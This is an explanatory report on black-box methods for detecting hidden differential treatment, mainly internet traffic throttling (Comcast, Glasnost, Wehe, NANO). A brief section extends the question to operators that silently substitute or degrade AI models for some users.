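# Black-box detection of hidden differential treatment by deployed AI systems

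## What hidden differential treatment is and why it is hard to prove

Hidden differential treatment occurs when the operator of an online service treats comparable users or requests differently without telling the affected people at the time. The treatment may depend on who sent a request, what it contains or what it is for. For example, an internet provider might slow one kind of traffic, or an AI company might give some customers a weaker model than the one they asked for. Outsiders can rarely inspect the operator's equipment or software, so they have to rely on black-box tests, in which they send inputs, observe the outputs and infer what happened in between. Network researchers began building such tests in the late 2000s, partly in response to a dispute over file sharing in the United States.

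### Comcast and BitTorrent

Around May 2007, customers of Comcast, then the second-largest internet provider in the United States, began complaining on web forums that their BitTorrent uploads kept failing. BitTorrent is a peer-to-peer system in which users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another, so each user uploads as well as downloads. A customer named Robb Topolski ran a packet sniffer, a program that records the small parcels of data (packets) entering and leaving a computer, and found that unexpected reset packets were closing the connections. A reset packet is a normal part of TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic. A computer sends one when something has gone wrong, and the computer that receives it closes the connection.

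The resets alone proved little, because the computer at the other end might really have sent them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, checked by recording both ends of the connection. *Packet Forgery by ISPs* (Eckersley, von Lohmann and Schoen, 2007) describes the test, in which EFF offered a public-domain book over BitTorrent from a Comcast line and tried to download it from elsewhere. One computer logged three to five resets that appeared to come from the other, but the other's log showed that it had sent none. The same was true in the other direction, so somebody in between was forging packets. To find out who, EFF repeated the test on lines from other providers, including AT&T and some overseas companies. In more than a dozen tests, only connections coming in to Comcast subscribers failed. Some users reported that Comcast was also cutting off large web downloads,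 and a few of EFF's own downloads seemed to break off, but EFF could not reproduce this reliably and made no accusation.

Comcast changed its account twice, according to *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2008), the ruling on the case by the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission. In August 2007 a spokesman said "we don't throttle any traffic". The Associated Press then ran its own tests across the country and reported in October that Comcast was interfering with traffic. Comcast responded by likening the practice to a telephone busy signal, but it would not give its criteria for a busy network, according to a Columbia University blog post, *More on Comcast Blocking Peer-to-Peer Traffic* (2007). It told the regulator that it sent resets only at times of peak congestion. Topolski tested that claim by uploading files at all hours, on every day of the week. Whatever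 the time, all his uploads over Gnutella, another peer-to-peer network, failed, and about 40% of his BitTorrent uploads ended in a reset. In July 2008 Comcast admitted that its system acted regardless of overall congestion or the time of day.

It was never quite clear how much traffic Comcast interrupted. The company admitted to interrupting about ten percent of peer-to-peer upload connections. Glasnost, a public testing tool from the Max Planck Institute, measured between twenty and eighty percent, depending on the time of day. That variation is compatible with Comcast's admission, because the number of peer-to-peer uploads in an area triggered the interruptions, not the total load on the network.

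In August 2008 the FCC ruled three to two that the practice was discriminatory and was not reasonable network management. It gave Comcast 30 days to disclose the details and until the end of the year to stop. In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2010), Judge Tatel set the order aside because he found that Congress had not given the FCC authority over the matter. The court did not rule on whether Comcast's conduct had been reasonable, and it did not question the technical evidence.

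### How a provider recognises and slows traffic

A packet carries its source and destination addresses, a port number that by convention indicates the kind of service, and its contents. A provider can sort traffic by any of these. *Monitoring Network Neutrality*, a survey by Garrett, Setenareski and colleagues, collects real cases. In 2005 the Canadian provider Telus blocked a website that members of a striking union had set up, which a provider can do using only the site's address. Users of the Belgian provider Belgacom reported that it blocked port 25, which carries outgoing email, for every mail service except its own.

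Sorting traffic by its contents takes more equipment. In deep packet inspection, a device on the provider's network reads the data itself as well as the addresses and looks for identifying patterns. The FCC compared Comcast's use of it to opening customers' mail. Choffnes, Gill and Mislove, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deployed DPI Middleboxes and Their Implications for Policymakers*, examined such devices and found that many of their rules are simple text matches. A device may treat traffic as Netflix video because it contains the string "netflix.com". One commercial product listed more than 700 applications it could tell apart. A web page or e-book that happens to contain "netflix.com" can be misclassified as video, and Choffnes and colleagues confirmed that such errors caused mobile providers to slow traffic they had not meant to target.

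Once a device has sorted the traffic, the provider can block it, break its connections with forged resets as Comcast did, or limit its speed. Traffic shaping holds packets in a queue so that the flow never exceeds a set rate. Policing discards packets that exceed the rate, and the sender has to transmit them again. In either case the customer sees a slow download, which an overloaded line or a distant server could also cause. Encryption hides the contents of packets from the provider but not their addresses, and it hides their size and timing only if the software takes extra steps.

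### Net neutrality law in 2026

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, whatever its source or content. The United States currently has no federal rule requiring this. The FCC adopted strong rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and voted to restore them in 2024. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the agency had no authority to restore them. New federal rules would need clear authorisation from Congress, which the law firm Perkins Coie considers unlikely in the near term (*Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down*, 2025).

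State laws fill part of the gap. California's is widely regarded as the strongest, but it is now in doubt because the federal government attached a term called Condition 50 to $1.42 billion in broadband funding for the state. Van Schewick (2026) explains in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* that the condition would stop California from enforcing its net neutrality law for fourteen years against any provider that receives the money, even on lines the money did not pay for. Johnson (2026) reported in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* that the state took the funds in November 2026 while disputing the condition. The federal agency that awards the money was not persuaded, according to Neenan (2026) in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*.

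The European Union's Open Internet Regulation has required equal treatment of internet traffic since 2016, while allowing reasonable traffic management. The European Commission has proposed folding it into a broader Digital Networks Act. Telecompaper's *Netnod signs joint statement warning of risks* reported that signatories of the statement fear this would weaken the rules. The Act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament's lead negotiator had put forward a report on it by late October 2026. *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn* (Stecher, 2026) criticises that report on behalf of the technology industry. All of these laws bind companies that sell internet access, so they do not oblige an AI company to treat its users' questions alike.

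### Where treatment can diverge in an AI service

A question typed into a chatbot passes through several stages, and an operator can introduce a difference at any of them. The question comes from an account with a payment plan, a country, a history of use and perhaps a warning flag. The operator's software adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally do not see and that may include details about the person asking. A safety classifier, usually a separate, smaller model, scores the question or the draft answer for prohibited content. On some services, a router chooses which of several models will reply, such as a cheaper one for easy questions. The model may also exist in more than one version, such as a compressed copy that costs less to run. Finally, the software produces the answer by sampling. The model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text,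 the software draws one at random, and the process repeats. Settings control how often the software picks unlikely fragments and how long the answer may be.

An AI service is harder to test than an internet line because the tester controls only one end of the exchange. EFF owned both Alice and Bob, so it could compare what one had sent with what the other had received. A person testing a chatbot has no second log to compare, because the other end is inside the company.

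The outcome for the user can take four forms. In a refusal, the service declines to answer. In a visible fallback, a different model answers, typically a weaker one, and the user is told. In silent substitution, a different or altered model answers under the name of the requested model. In silent degradation, the named model answers, but the operator deliberately makes the answer worse, for example by adding a hidden instruction or cutting the computing time. A user who meets a refusal or a visible fallback can rephrase, complain or go to a competitor, but one who gets a silently degraded answer may just conclude that the model is bad at the task. Comcast's customers were in this position because their software wrongly reported that the remote computer had closed the connection.

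Some differential treatment is only partly hidden. A user may see a refusal but not the reason for it. A company may also describe a fallback in a technical document that hardly any of its users will read, so the treatment is publicly disclosed but still hidden from the person it affects at the time.

### The reasons operators give

Unequal treatment is often defensible. The classic reason is congestion, and even EFF accepted that some customers use far more capacity than others and that slowing them can relieve a network. Operators also have to deal with abuse such as spam, automated scraping and shared accounts. Price tiers are another common reason, since people who pay more expect more, but they can cause harm. Van Schewick recounts that during a huge California wildfire in 2018, Verizon slowed a fire department's mobile connection so much that it was useless, and would not restore it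 until the department bought a more expensive plan. AI companies also treat users differently for safety reasons. They restrict help with biological weapons or with breaking into computers, and may give vetted professionals more access than the public.

The FCC sensibly tested such reasons by asking how well the practice fitted the goal. It assumed that relieving congestion was important, then found that Comcast's method fitted that goal badly. The resets affected customers who used little capacity, and did so at quiet hours, but did not affect heavy users of other programs. Comcast could have slowed its heaviest users whatever software they ran, or charged them for the excess.

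None of these reasons automatically justifies secrecy. An operator can fairly argue that publishing a rule's exact trigger would teach abusers how to avoid it. That supports keeping the rule's details private, but it is a weaker reason for hiding from a user that the rule has just affected them.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Accusations of hidden treatment tend to treat three claims as one. The weakest is that outcomes differ. Vuze, a company that distributed video over BitTorrent, gathered data from over a thousand networks and found that peer-to-peer connections broke more often and more persistently for Comcast's customers than for anyone else's. The difference was real, but poor cabling or unusual customers might have caused it.

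A stronger claim is that the operator's system causes the difference. EFF's two logs and its tests on other providers' lines supported that claim because they ruled out almost every other explanation.

The strongest claim is that the operator intends the difference, and there is little outside evidence for it. The text-matching devices that slowed the wrong traffic caused a difference that nobody intended. A language model can likewise give one group worse answers because of a pattern in its training data, without anyone at the company having chosen that. Comcast's own admission established that it had set out to interrupt peer-to-peer uploads, but its motive remained in dispute. Comcast cited congestion, while the FCC observed that video over BitTorrent competed with Comcast's own video-on-demand business. The FCC decided the case on the effects, so it did not have to settle the motive.

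Outside tests cannot reveal a company's intent, but they can rule out a reason it gives. Topolski's round-the-clock tests showed that Comcast's claim to interfere with traffic only at peak hours was false. EFF found that a small file sent from a line that had been idle for a day triggered the same resets as one sent after 500 megabytes of uploads, which was evidence against the idea that Comcast was targeting heavy users.

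### Chance, confounders and power

Suppose a café accepts vouchers, and a customer, Maria, suspects that the staff make voucher customers wait longer. She times her visits for a month and finds that she waits longer on average when she uses a voucher. Perhaps she mostly uses vouchers at lunchtime, when the queue is long. The lunch rush is then a confounder, another cause that varies with the one she suspects and could produce the same difference.

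Or perhaps the café treats everyone alike and her slow days happened to fall on voucher days. Her comparison would then be a false positive, a result that indicates discrimination where there is none. If hundreds of customers run the same check, a few will get a false positive by chance, and they are the most likely to post about it.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and miss a real difference. If the staff do add half a minute for voucher customers, but ordinary waits range from two minutes to ten, Maria would probably miss the delay in five visits and detect it in five hundred. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. Five visits have very little power, so Maria would learn almost nothing from finding no difference.

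Garrett and colleagues list congestion, other traffic on the same link and load balancing (spreading traffic over several routes) as things that testers can mistake for discrimination on the internet, just as Maria could mistake the effects of a lunch rush for it. AI services also have busy hours, as well as unannounced updates and randomness from sampling. Maria's best option is to bring a friend and have both of them order the same coffee at the same moment, one with a voucher and one with cash. They then swap payment methods and repeat the test on many different days. Because they order together, the rush slows both of them equally.

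## Paired tests of internet traffic

Maria and her friend are running a paired test, since their two orders differ only in the payment method. A paired test of an internet line sends two flows of data that differ only in the feature suspected of triggering different treatment. Glasnost, the tool that measured Comcast's interruptions, let ordinary internet users do this from a web page. Dischinger, Marcon and colleagues describe its design in *Glasnost* (2010). When the user pressed a button, the browser downloaded a small program that exchanged data with one of the project's servers for about six minutes and then displayed a result. Ease of use mattered, because an earlier tool from the same researchers had required administrator rights and attracted fewer than fifty people. Between March 2008 and September 2009, 368,815 people on the networks of 5,846 providers ran Glasnost.

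### Two flows that differ in one respect

Glasnost's main test compared two flows between the user's computer and a server. One imitated BitTorrent. The two machines exchanged 68-byte greetings, then 166-byte lists of the file pieces each held, and after a few more short messages one of them sent a 256-kilobyte piece. The other flow had the same message sizes, order and port numbers, but carried random bytes. A provider whose equipment searched packets for BitTorrent messages would slow only the imitation. To find out whether a provider sorted traffic by port instead, Glasnost moved one of the flows from port 6881, which BitTorrent programs commonly use, to port 10009, which belongs to no particular application.

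Both flows ran between the same two computers, so a slow laptop or a distant server affected them equally. The main remaining confounder was other traffic on the line, such as a housemate starting a video. Maria and her friend dealt with the lunch rush by ordering at the same moment, but two flows on one line compete for capacity. Dischinger and colleagues found that running the flows together made the measurements worse, so they alternated them. Alternating was not enough on its own, because two identical flows sent back to back once differed in speed by a factor of three.

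### Discarding noisy tests and setting a threshold

To allow for interference from other traffic, Glasnost originally ran each kind of flow five times, for a minute each. Other traffic can slow a run but never speed it up, so the fastest run is the best estimate of the line's speed without interference. If the median run was more than 20% slower than the fastest, Glasnost discarded the test. Suppose the five runs reach 10, 9.8, 9.5, 9 and 4 megabits per second (Mbps). The median is 9.5, only 5% below the maximum, so the test is kept despite the one slow run. With runs of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 4 Mbps, the median is 40% below the maximum and the test is discarded. In a month of trials on 3,705 home connections, about 85% of upload tests and 76% of download tests passed this check.

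Glasnost then compared the fastest BitTorrent run with the fastest random run and reported differential treatment if their speeds differed by more than a set threshold. Dischinger and colleagues chose the threshold using 302 tests from providers they knew did not discriminate, so any positive result was false. Thresholds below 20% produced many false positives. At 20%, the false positive rate fell to 0.58%, a rough estimate because it represents only about two of the 302 tests. Eliminating those would have required a threshold of 40%. The team settled on 20%, so Glasnost would miss any smaller slowdown.

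The full test of both content and ports took 20 minutes, and only 40% of users stayed to the end. The researchers cut it to two runs of 20 seconds for each kind of flow, after which more than 80% stayed. To measure how this affected accuracy, they went back to the long tests and kept only the data that a short test would have collected. About a quarter of the previously usable tests became too noisy to use. Among the rest, the short test gave a false positive in 2.8% of cases. Raising the threshold to 50% reduced this to 0.7% but increased the rate of missed cases from 0.9% to 1.7%. The researchers calculated these rates by assuming the long test was correct, so the rates do not count slowdowns that both versions missed.

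With a 50% threshold, Glasnost would miss a provider that slowed BitTorrent by 40%. The researchers accepted this because they thought a false accusation was worse than a missed offence. Earlier, widely publicised studies had accused providers of policies they never had, and a tool that did the same would quickly lose credibility. Even a 0.7% false positive rate among 368,815 users would have produced about 2,600 false accusations if no provider had touched BitTorrent. The researchers also kept the raw data behind every positive result in case a provider challenged it. The emails they received reflected this caution. Of more than a hundred messages, none complained of a false positive, but about 6% came from people who were sure that their provider slowed BitTorrent, sometimes because the provider had announced it, although Glasnost had found nothing.

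### What Glasnost found, and how its makers checked it

About 10% of users got a positive result, but people who suspected their provider were more likely to take the test, so the figure can't be applied to the internet as a whole. Among the thirty providers with the highest share of positive results, more than half slowed only uploads. Typically only about a fifth of a provider's testers were affected, perhaps because the provider targeted heavy users or had installed the equipment in only part of its network. Of thirty providers with enough tests at both peak and quiet times, slightly more than half slowed BitTorrent at both, so congestion is unlikely to have been the only reason. Outright blocking of the kind Comcast had practised was rare by then.

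Dischinger and colleagues checked Glasnost against a known policy at Kabel Deutschland, a German provider that had said publicly that it slowed file-sharing programs between 6 p.m. and midnight. From a customer's line, they tested three such programs and three other kinds of traffic, including web pages and email. Glasnost detected slowing of all three file-sharing programs and none of the others. When they sent the other traffic through ports that file-sharing programs normally use, it slowed down too. The company was evidently sorting traffic by port as well as by content, and so was also slowing some traffic that was not file sharing, which its announcement had not mentioned.

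A check like this is called a positive control. It confirms that the test can detect an effect that is known to be present. The 302 tests on honest providers served as negative controls, which check that the test finds nothing when there is nothing to find. A test needs both kinds of control, because otherwise a positive result may be a false alarm, or a result of "no difference" may only mean that the test does not work.

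Glasnost closed in February 2017, after web browsers stopped supporting the technology it ran on, according to the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems.

### Recording and replaying real apps

By then the main worry had shifted from BitTorrent to providers' treatment of video, and their equipment could single out one company's app. Imitating each app by hand would have taken too long, because one commercial shaping device came with about 2,000 application filters, which the manufacturer updated every few months. *Identifying Traffic Differentiation in Mobile Networks* (Molavi Kakhki, Razaghpanah and colleagues, 2015) proposed recording real app traffic instead. The system captures all the traffic between an app, such as YouTube, and its servers. A phone and a server belonging to the researchers then replay the recording, sending the same bytes in the same order with the same pauses.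 The replay should look like YouTube traffic to a device that reads packet contents.

The system sends the replay twice, once with its contents exposed to any device along the way and once through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel that hides the contents. If the exposed replay is slower, a device probably recognised it.

The researchers first used random bytes for the comparison, as Glasnost had, but found that this could mislead. Unlike their predecessors, they could see how shaping devices classified each flow, because they had installed two commercial ones in a laboratory network and could set the rules themselves. They set one device to limit YouTube to 1 Mbps and file sharing to 0.5 Mbps. It correctly recognised the replayed YouTube recording and slowed it to 1 Mbps. But when they replaced the contents with random bytes and used random ports, the device classified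 the flow as file sharing and slowed it even more. A tester who relied on that comparison would have concluded that the network favoured YouTube.

Molavi Kakhki and colleagues also used the laboratory devices to find which details a replay has to preserve. They altered the recording one feature at a time and watched how the classification changed. The classification depended on the web command "GET" at the start of the first packet and the word "youtube" somewhere in that packet. Adding one random byte before the command disguised the video, while changes to later packets made no difference. Encrypted connections were recognisable too, because the phone's opening message normally includes the website's name in readable form, in a field called the Server Name Indication (SNI).

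The tunnel is also an imperfect baseline. Encryption adds data to each packet, which reduced speed by less than 2% for YouTube and Netflix but by almost 16% for Skype, whose packets are small. A provider may also slow VPN traffic. On H2O, a small American mobile carrier, replays with random contents ran faster than both the exposed replays and the ones in the tunnel, so the carrier seems to have slowed VPN traffic as well as streaming. If it had slowed both equally, comparing the exposed replays with the ones in the tunnel would have shown no difference.

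### Comparing whole distributions of speeds

Glasnost compared only the fastest runs, which discards most of the data. Another approach compares all the speeds that the phone measured during each replay. For each replay, plotting the share of measurements at or below each speed gives a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test takes the largest vertical gap between the two curves and calculates how often a gap at least that large would arise if both sets of measurements came from the same distribution.

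The following invented figures show what the KS test can and cannot tell apart.

| Case | Exposed replay (Mbps) | Hidden replay (Mbps) | KS gap | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial difference | 4.90, 4.91, 4.92, 4.93, 4.94 | 5.00, 5.01, 5.02, 5.03, 5.04 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Throttling | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 2.19 |

In the trivial case, all five exposed measurements are below 4.95 Mbps and none of the hidden ones are, so the KS gap is 1, the largest possible. Only 2 of the 252 ways of dividing ten different numbers into two groups of five separate them completely, so this would happen by chance 0.8% of the time. The difference is therefore statistically significant, but no viewer would notice it. The throttled case has the same KS gap, although the exposed replay is less than a third as fast.

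Molavi Kakhki and colleagues added an "area test" to deal with this. It divides the area between the two curves by the lower of the two peak speeds. When the curves do not cross, the area equals the difference between the averages, so the score is 0.10 / 4.94 = 0.02 in the trivial case and 3.5 / 1.6 = 2.19 in the throttled case. The system reported differential treatment only if the KS test was significant and the area score exceeded a threshold of 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the app. Requiring a minimum difference also helps guard against a weakness in the KS calculation, which assumes that the measurements are independent. Successive speeds on one connection are not, so the calculated probabilities tend to be too small.

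The researchers could check these methods against the known settings of the laboratory devices. When they capped an app below its average speed, the KS and area tests detected the cap every time, provided the network was otherwise clean. When they set the cap above the app's top speed, both tests correctly found no effect on the app, while Glasnost's method reported differential treatment every time, because it sent data as fast as it could and hit a cap the app would never have reached. The researchers counted these results as false positives. That is fair if the question is whether the app is affected, but the device was applying a special rule to that traffic, and someone looking for such rules might prefer Glasnost's result.

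Caps between an app's average and top speeds were harder to judge. The KS test detected them between 40% and 67% of the time, depending on the app, while the area test mostly did not. The researchers chose the area test for their app because, like Glasnost's designers, they preferred missing a case to making a false accusation. On a network that lost many packets, the area test's accuracy fell but stayed above 70%. None of the methods worked when losses exceeded about 1.5%.

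In the field, the researchers ran 4,786 replays from mobile networks in five countries and found slowing on three small American carriers, all of which limited YouTube. The largest reduction was 65%, for the music service Spotify on H2O. When the researchers repeated the tests in August 2015, two months after new FCC rules took effect, the slowing had stopped. They suspected the rules were the reason.

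### A million tests with Wehe

The same research group turned the method into Wehe, a free phone app. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues, 2019) covers the app's first year of data, in which 126,249 users of 2,735 providers ran 1,045,413 tests in 183 countries and regions. The app contained recordings of five video services, Spotify and a Skype video call.

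Wehe replaced the VPN with a simpler comparison, sending the recording once unchanged and once with every bit inverted, so that 0s become 1s and 1s become 0s. This makes text such as "netflix.com" unreadable without changing the size or timing of any packet. The group had found that inverted bits, unlike random ones, did not trigger other rules in shaping devices. Wehe detects a difference if the KS test is significant at the 5% level, at least 95% of repeated KS tests on random subsets of the data agree, and the average speeds differ by at least 10%. It then runs the pair again and tells the user only if both pairs show a difference. M-Lab's *WeHe*, a guide from the research platform that now hosts the data, lists the same three conditions.

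A test on one phone can still go wrong, for example when the signal fades halfway through, so Li and colleagues pooled the results. For each combination of provider and app, they compared the distribution of speeds from all the original replays with the distribution from all the inverted replays. A weak signal is as likely to slow an original replay as an inverted one, so with enough tests it affects both distributions about equally.

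Most providers had too few tests. More than 60% of all tests came from the United States, where the big carriers dominated, with about 69,000 tests on Verizon alone. To qualify, a provider needed either 100 tests in total or ten in which the app had reported a difference, and only 144 of the 2,735 qualified. The researchers chose these minimums because they avoided false positives. However, a provider with fewer than 100 tests could qualify only through positive results, so the share of the 144 that throttled is probably higher than the share among all providers.

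Pooling tests also let Li and colleagues identify the speed limit. If a carrier caps YouTube at 2 Mbps, many tests by different customers should cluster around that speed. The researchers looked for clusters in the original replays and ignored any that also appeared in the inverted ones. On the American carrier Sprint, for example, YouTube replays clustered around 2 and 10 Mbps. The inverted replays also clustered around 10 Mbps, so that limit did not depend on content, and the researchers concluded that Sprint capped YouTube at 2 Mbps.

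As a positive control, the researchers bought SIM cards from the four largest American mobile carriers, choosing plans whose descriptions suggested reduced video quality. They ran every Wehe test ten times on each card. Whenever they found throttling in the laboratory, the pooled data from the public showed it too. This was a weaker check than the one with the shaping devices because the carriers did not say which services they slowed. The laboratory and public tests used the same replays, so both could have missed the same throttling.

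### What Wehe found

Thirty providers in seven countries throttled at least one app. Most were mobile carriers, and nearly all targeted video, YouTube most often. The usual limit was 1.5 Mbps, which roughly matches the lower-quality video that some plans advertised. Two providers in the United Arab Emirates blocked Skype, so its speed there was zero. Nine other providers showed a difference between original and inverted replays but no fixed speed limit, and the researchers could not explain why.

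Carriers did not treat all video alike. T-Mobile let the first seven megabytes of a Netflix stream through at full speed before slowing it, but throttled YouTube from the start. This difference could give one company an advantage over another, but it does not prove that the carrier intended to. David Choffnes, who leads the project, told Fortune (2019) that a carrier might try to slow all video but miss some services because those services had changed how they delivered it.

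The data also undermined the common excuse that carriers throttle video only to relieve congestion. If they did, throttling should have been more common during the day than in the small hours. Li and colleagues found no such pattern in 60 of the 71 combinations of provider and app tested at both times. In seven, they found less throttling at busy times, most likely because the network was already too slow for either replay to reach the cap. Congestion can therefore hide throttling, so a test run only at peak times may miss it.

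Wehe's data showed that the carrier Sprint slowed Skype video calls until about September 2018. In October, Sprint disputed the findings, telling the researchers that it did not single out Skype or any other content provider. The researchers tested a Sprint SIM card in January 2019 and found no slowing of Skype, but they found that Sprint was slowing particular video services, so its broader denial was false.

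By January 2025, users had run more than 2.5 million Wehe tests. In Scientific American's *What the End of U.S. Net Neutrality Means*, Choffnes said that the results had hardly changed. He said that Wehe detected throttling on at least one plan from every American wireless provider, while fixed-line providers did not throttle. He had seen no carrier change its behaviour in response to a federal or state rule since the app came out in 2017. The three small carriers that apparently stopped throttling in 2015 may therefore have been exceptions, or may have stopped for another reason.

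### How regulators used it

American senators, state legislators and federal agencies drew on Wehe's findings, and the French telecoms regulator, Arcep, adopted the app as an official tool in November 2018. Two years later, Arcep (2020) announced that people in France had run nearly 145,000 tests without detecting any differential treatment. It had worked with Choffnes's team to add French video services and a port test, which compares the speed of encrypted web traffic on each of twelve common ports with its speed on port 443, the usual port for such traffic.

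Arcep can investigate providers and fine them up to 3% of their revenue. It does not treat a result from the app as proof of an offence, but it invites users who find a difference to report it so that its staff can investigate. M-Lab's guide overstates what a positive result means by describing it as a sign of deliberate policy and not of random congestion. The app's description in Apple's store, Northeastern University's *Wehe*, is more accurate in warning that nobody can infer a breach of the EU's Open Internet Regulation from an individual positive result. A single test can be wrong, and even a correct one cannot show whether the regulation permits what the provider is doing.

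French interest in the app seems to have declined. Arcep's *The State of the Internet in France* (2023) reports 35,961 tests in 2022, and Advanced Television's *Big tech players 53% of France internet traffic* (2024) reports a little over 13,000 in 2023. Fewer tests mean less statistical power, especially for small providers. A more basic problem is that more tests cannot show whether nobody found throttling because French providers obey the law or because their equipment did not recognise the replays.

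### When the equipment does not recognise the probe

Khandkar and Hanawal (2021), in *Challenges in Net Neutrality Violation Detection*, argued that this failure could happen in practice. They placed a commercial traffic-shaping device between a client and a server. When they played YouTube in an ordinary browser, the device labelled the traffic as YouTube. When they replayed a recording of encrypted YouTube traffic, as they understood Wehe to do, the device labelled it only as generic encrypted web traffic. A provider using that device to slow YouTube would slow real viewers but neither of Wehe's replays, so the app would find no difference.

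They proposed starting the replay with a normal encrypted handshake that includes the real service's SNI, so that the device can read the name it uses to identify the service. When they added the name, the device correctly labelled the replay as YouTube. They also objected that Wehe sent encrypted traffic through port 80, which normally carries unencrypted web pages, so devices may not check for an encrypted handshake there.

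The objection is sound in principle, but the experiment is weaker evidence against Wehe than it may seem. Khandkar and Hanawal tested the device with a client and server they wrote to imitate the Wehe app, instead of the app's own traffic, because the app did not give them the logs they needed. The imitation may have left out something that the app sends. Li and colleagues say that Wehe replays the exact encrypted bytes it recorded, and a complete recording would include the opening message with the service's name. Wehe had also detected throttling of YouTube on many networks using an encrypted recording, so the equipment on those networks must have recognised the replay. Khandkar and Hanawal showed that one device could fail to recognise a replay like Wehe's, which is a reason to doubt Wehe's negative results on networks where nobody has checked for this, but not its positive results.

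Wehe's developers do not appear to have published a direct reply. Wehe's *Technical details*, a page on the project's site, says the team confirmed that its tests triggered throttling on several networks and commercial devices. This is a relevant positive control, but the page does not list the devices or say when the team last tried them. In July 2026, the site still offered the app for Android and iPhone as beta software, and M-Lab still made its data freely available.

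Recordings also go out of date. In January 2019 Amazon changed how it delivered video, and Wehe needed a new recording. Encryption that hides the SNI may bring a bigger change. Li and colleagues expect that providers would then try to recognise video by the size and timing of its packets. They believe their method would still work because the replays preserve those patterns, but the inverted replay preserves them too. A device that recognised video this way would slow both replays equally, and Wehe would find no difference. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge this and say they would need a second comparison whose traffic does not resemble any app's.

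A negative result is therefore only as good as the evidence that the probe would have triggered a rule if there had been one. That evidence is easiest to get when the rule is already known, as with Kabel Deutschland's published policy or the devices in the laboratory. No French provider is known to throttle in this way, so Arcep could instead run its current recordings through the models of shaping device that French providers use, with each one set to slow the service in question. If a device slowed the recordings as intended, the many negative results from networks that use it would become fairly strong evidence that those providers were not singling out these services by their content. If it did not slow them, those results would not be evidence either way about whether the providers were throttling.

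## Comparisons across internet providers and network paths

A paired test works only if the tester can guess what triggers the different treatment and can send a probe that the provider's equipment will recognise. Without these, a tester may still learn something by watching how a service performs for its real users. If video is slow for one provider's customers and fast for everyone else's, that provider may be slowing it. This comparison needs no artificial traffic, but the customers of two providers differ in many other ways.

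### NANO and stratification

*Detecting network neutrality violations with causal inference* (Tariq, Motiwala and colleagues, 2009) presents NANO, a system that tries to remove those other differences. *Modeling Performance of Internet-Based Services Using Causal Reasoning* (Tariq, 2010) describes the method in full. Volunteers install a program that monitors their ordinary traffic and reports each connection's speed, the delay before the other end responds, and signs of lost packets or sudden disconnection.

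The program also records possible confounders. These include the user's operating system and application, how busy the processor is, the locations of the user and the server, and the time of day. Users enter facts the program cannot measure, such as their type of contract. Any of these could differ between providers. For example, a provider popular with universities probably has more Linux users than one that mainly serves homes.

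Ideally, researchers would assign people to providers at random, so that each provider's customers were similar on average. People are unlikely to switch providers for an experiment, so NANO uses stratification instead. It sorts the measurements into groups, or strata, with similar values for all the recorded confounders, and compares providers only within each stratum. The following invented example has two providers and one confounder, the time of day.

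| Time of download | Provider A | Provider B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 20 downloads, average 30 Mbps | 80 downloads, average 30 Mbps | 0 |
| Evening | 80 downloads, average 10 Mbps | 20 downloads, average 10 Mbps | 0 |
| All | 100 downloads, average 14 Mbps | 100 downloads, average 26 Mbps | −12 Mbps |

Provider A is 12 Mbps slower overall only because its customers do most of their downloading in the evening, when the service is slow for everyone. Within each period, the two providers perform equally well.

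With more than two providers, NANO needs a baseline that represents how the service would perform without the provider under suspicion. Comparing it with a single rival would be risky, because the rival might be slowing the same service. NANO therefore averages over all the other providers with customers in the stratum. For stratum s, the estimated effect is

θ(s) = Y₁(s) − Y₀(s),

where Y₁(s) is the average performance through the suspected provider and Y₀(s) is the baseline. If Y measures speed, a negative θ means that the provider makes the service slower. NANO then averages θ over all strata and calculates a confidence interval, a range that indicates how much the estimate could be off by chance.

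The final average gives every stratum equal weight, which can make a serious problem look small. Suppose a provider slows video by 6 Mbps for four hours each evening but not at other times. With one stratum per hour, the average effect is only −1 Mbps, even if most customers watch during those four hours, so it helps to examine the strata separately too. NANO does this to try to infer the provider's rule. It labels each stratum as slowed or not slowed, then uses a decision tree, a standard learning algorithm, to find the features that best separate the two groups.

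If most providers slow a service, the average used as the baseline is also slow, and none of them stands out. Tariq suggests comparing against the best provider instead, or against a laboratory measurement of the service.

### How NANO performed in trials

Tariq evaluated NANO in a network laboratory with five artificial providers, whose simulated customers downloaded files from real computers around the world. Three providers were neutral and two, D1 and D2, discriminated. In one experiment, D1 dropped 0.1% of web packets and D2 dropped 0.3%. To make this hard to detect, Tariq had their customers use nearby servers, which are usually faster, more often than most of the neutral providers' customers did. As a result, D1 and D2 looked as fast as the neutral providers, or faster.

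After stratifying by server location, NANO estimated that D1 reduced speed by 109 ± 39 kilobits per second (kbps) and D2 by 425 ± 72 kbps. Both 90% confidence intervals excluded zero. Estimates for the three neutral providers ranged from 2 to 15 kbps above the baseline, and all three intervals included zero. Stratification can therefore reveal discrimination that a raw comparison would miss and avoid false findings of discrimination.

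In another experiment, D1 slowed one web service only after a connection had carried 10,000 packets, as a provider might do to long downloads. NANO detected the slowing and found no effect on a second service that D1 did not slow. The decision tree estimated the limit at 10,103 packets and classified 89% of the strata correctly.

Tariq's analysis used about 100,000 measurements in 1,900 strata. When Tariq repeated it with a fifth of the data, the confidence intervals became 1.8 to 2.7 times as wide, close to the expected factor of √5, or about 2.2. Real users vary far more than simulated ones. Stratifying by 24 hours, 10 cities, 4 browsers and 2 kinds of connection already produces 1,920 strata, and each needs customers of several providers. Tariq used only the strata in which at least three of the five providers had 20 or more measurements.

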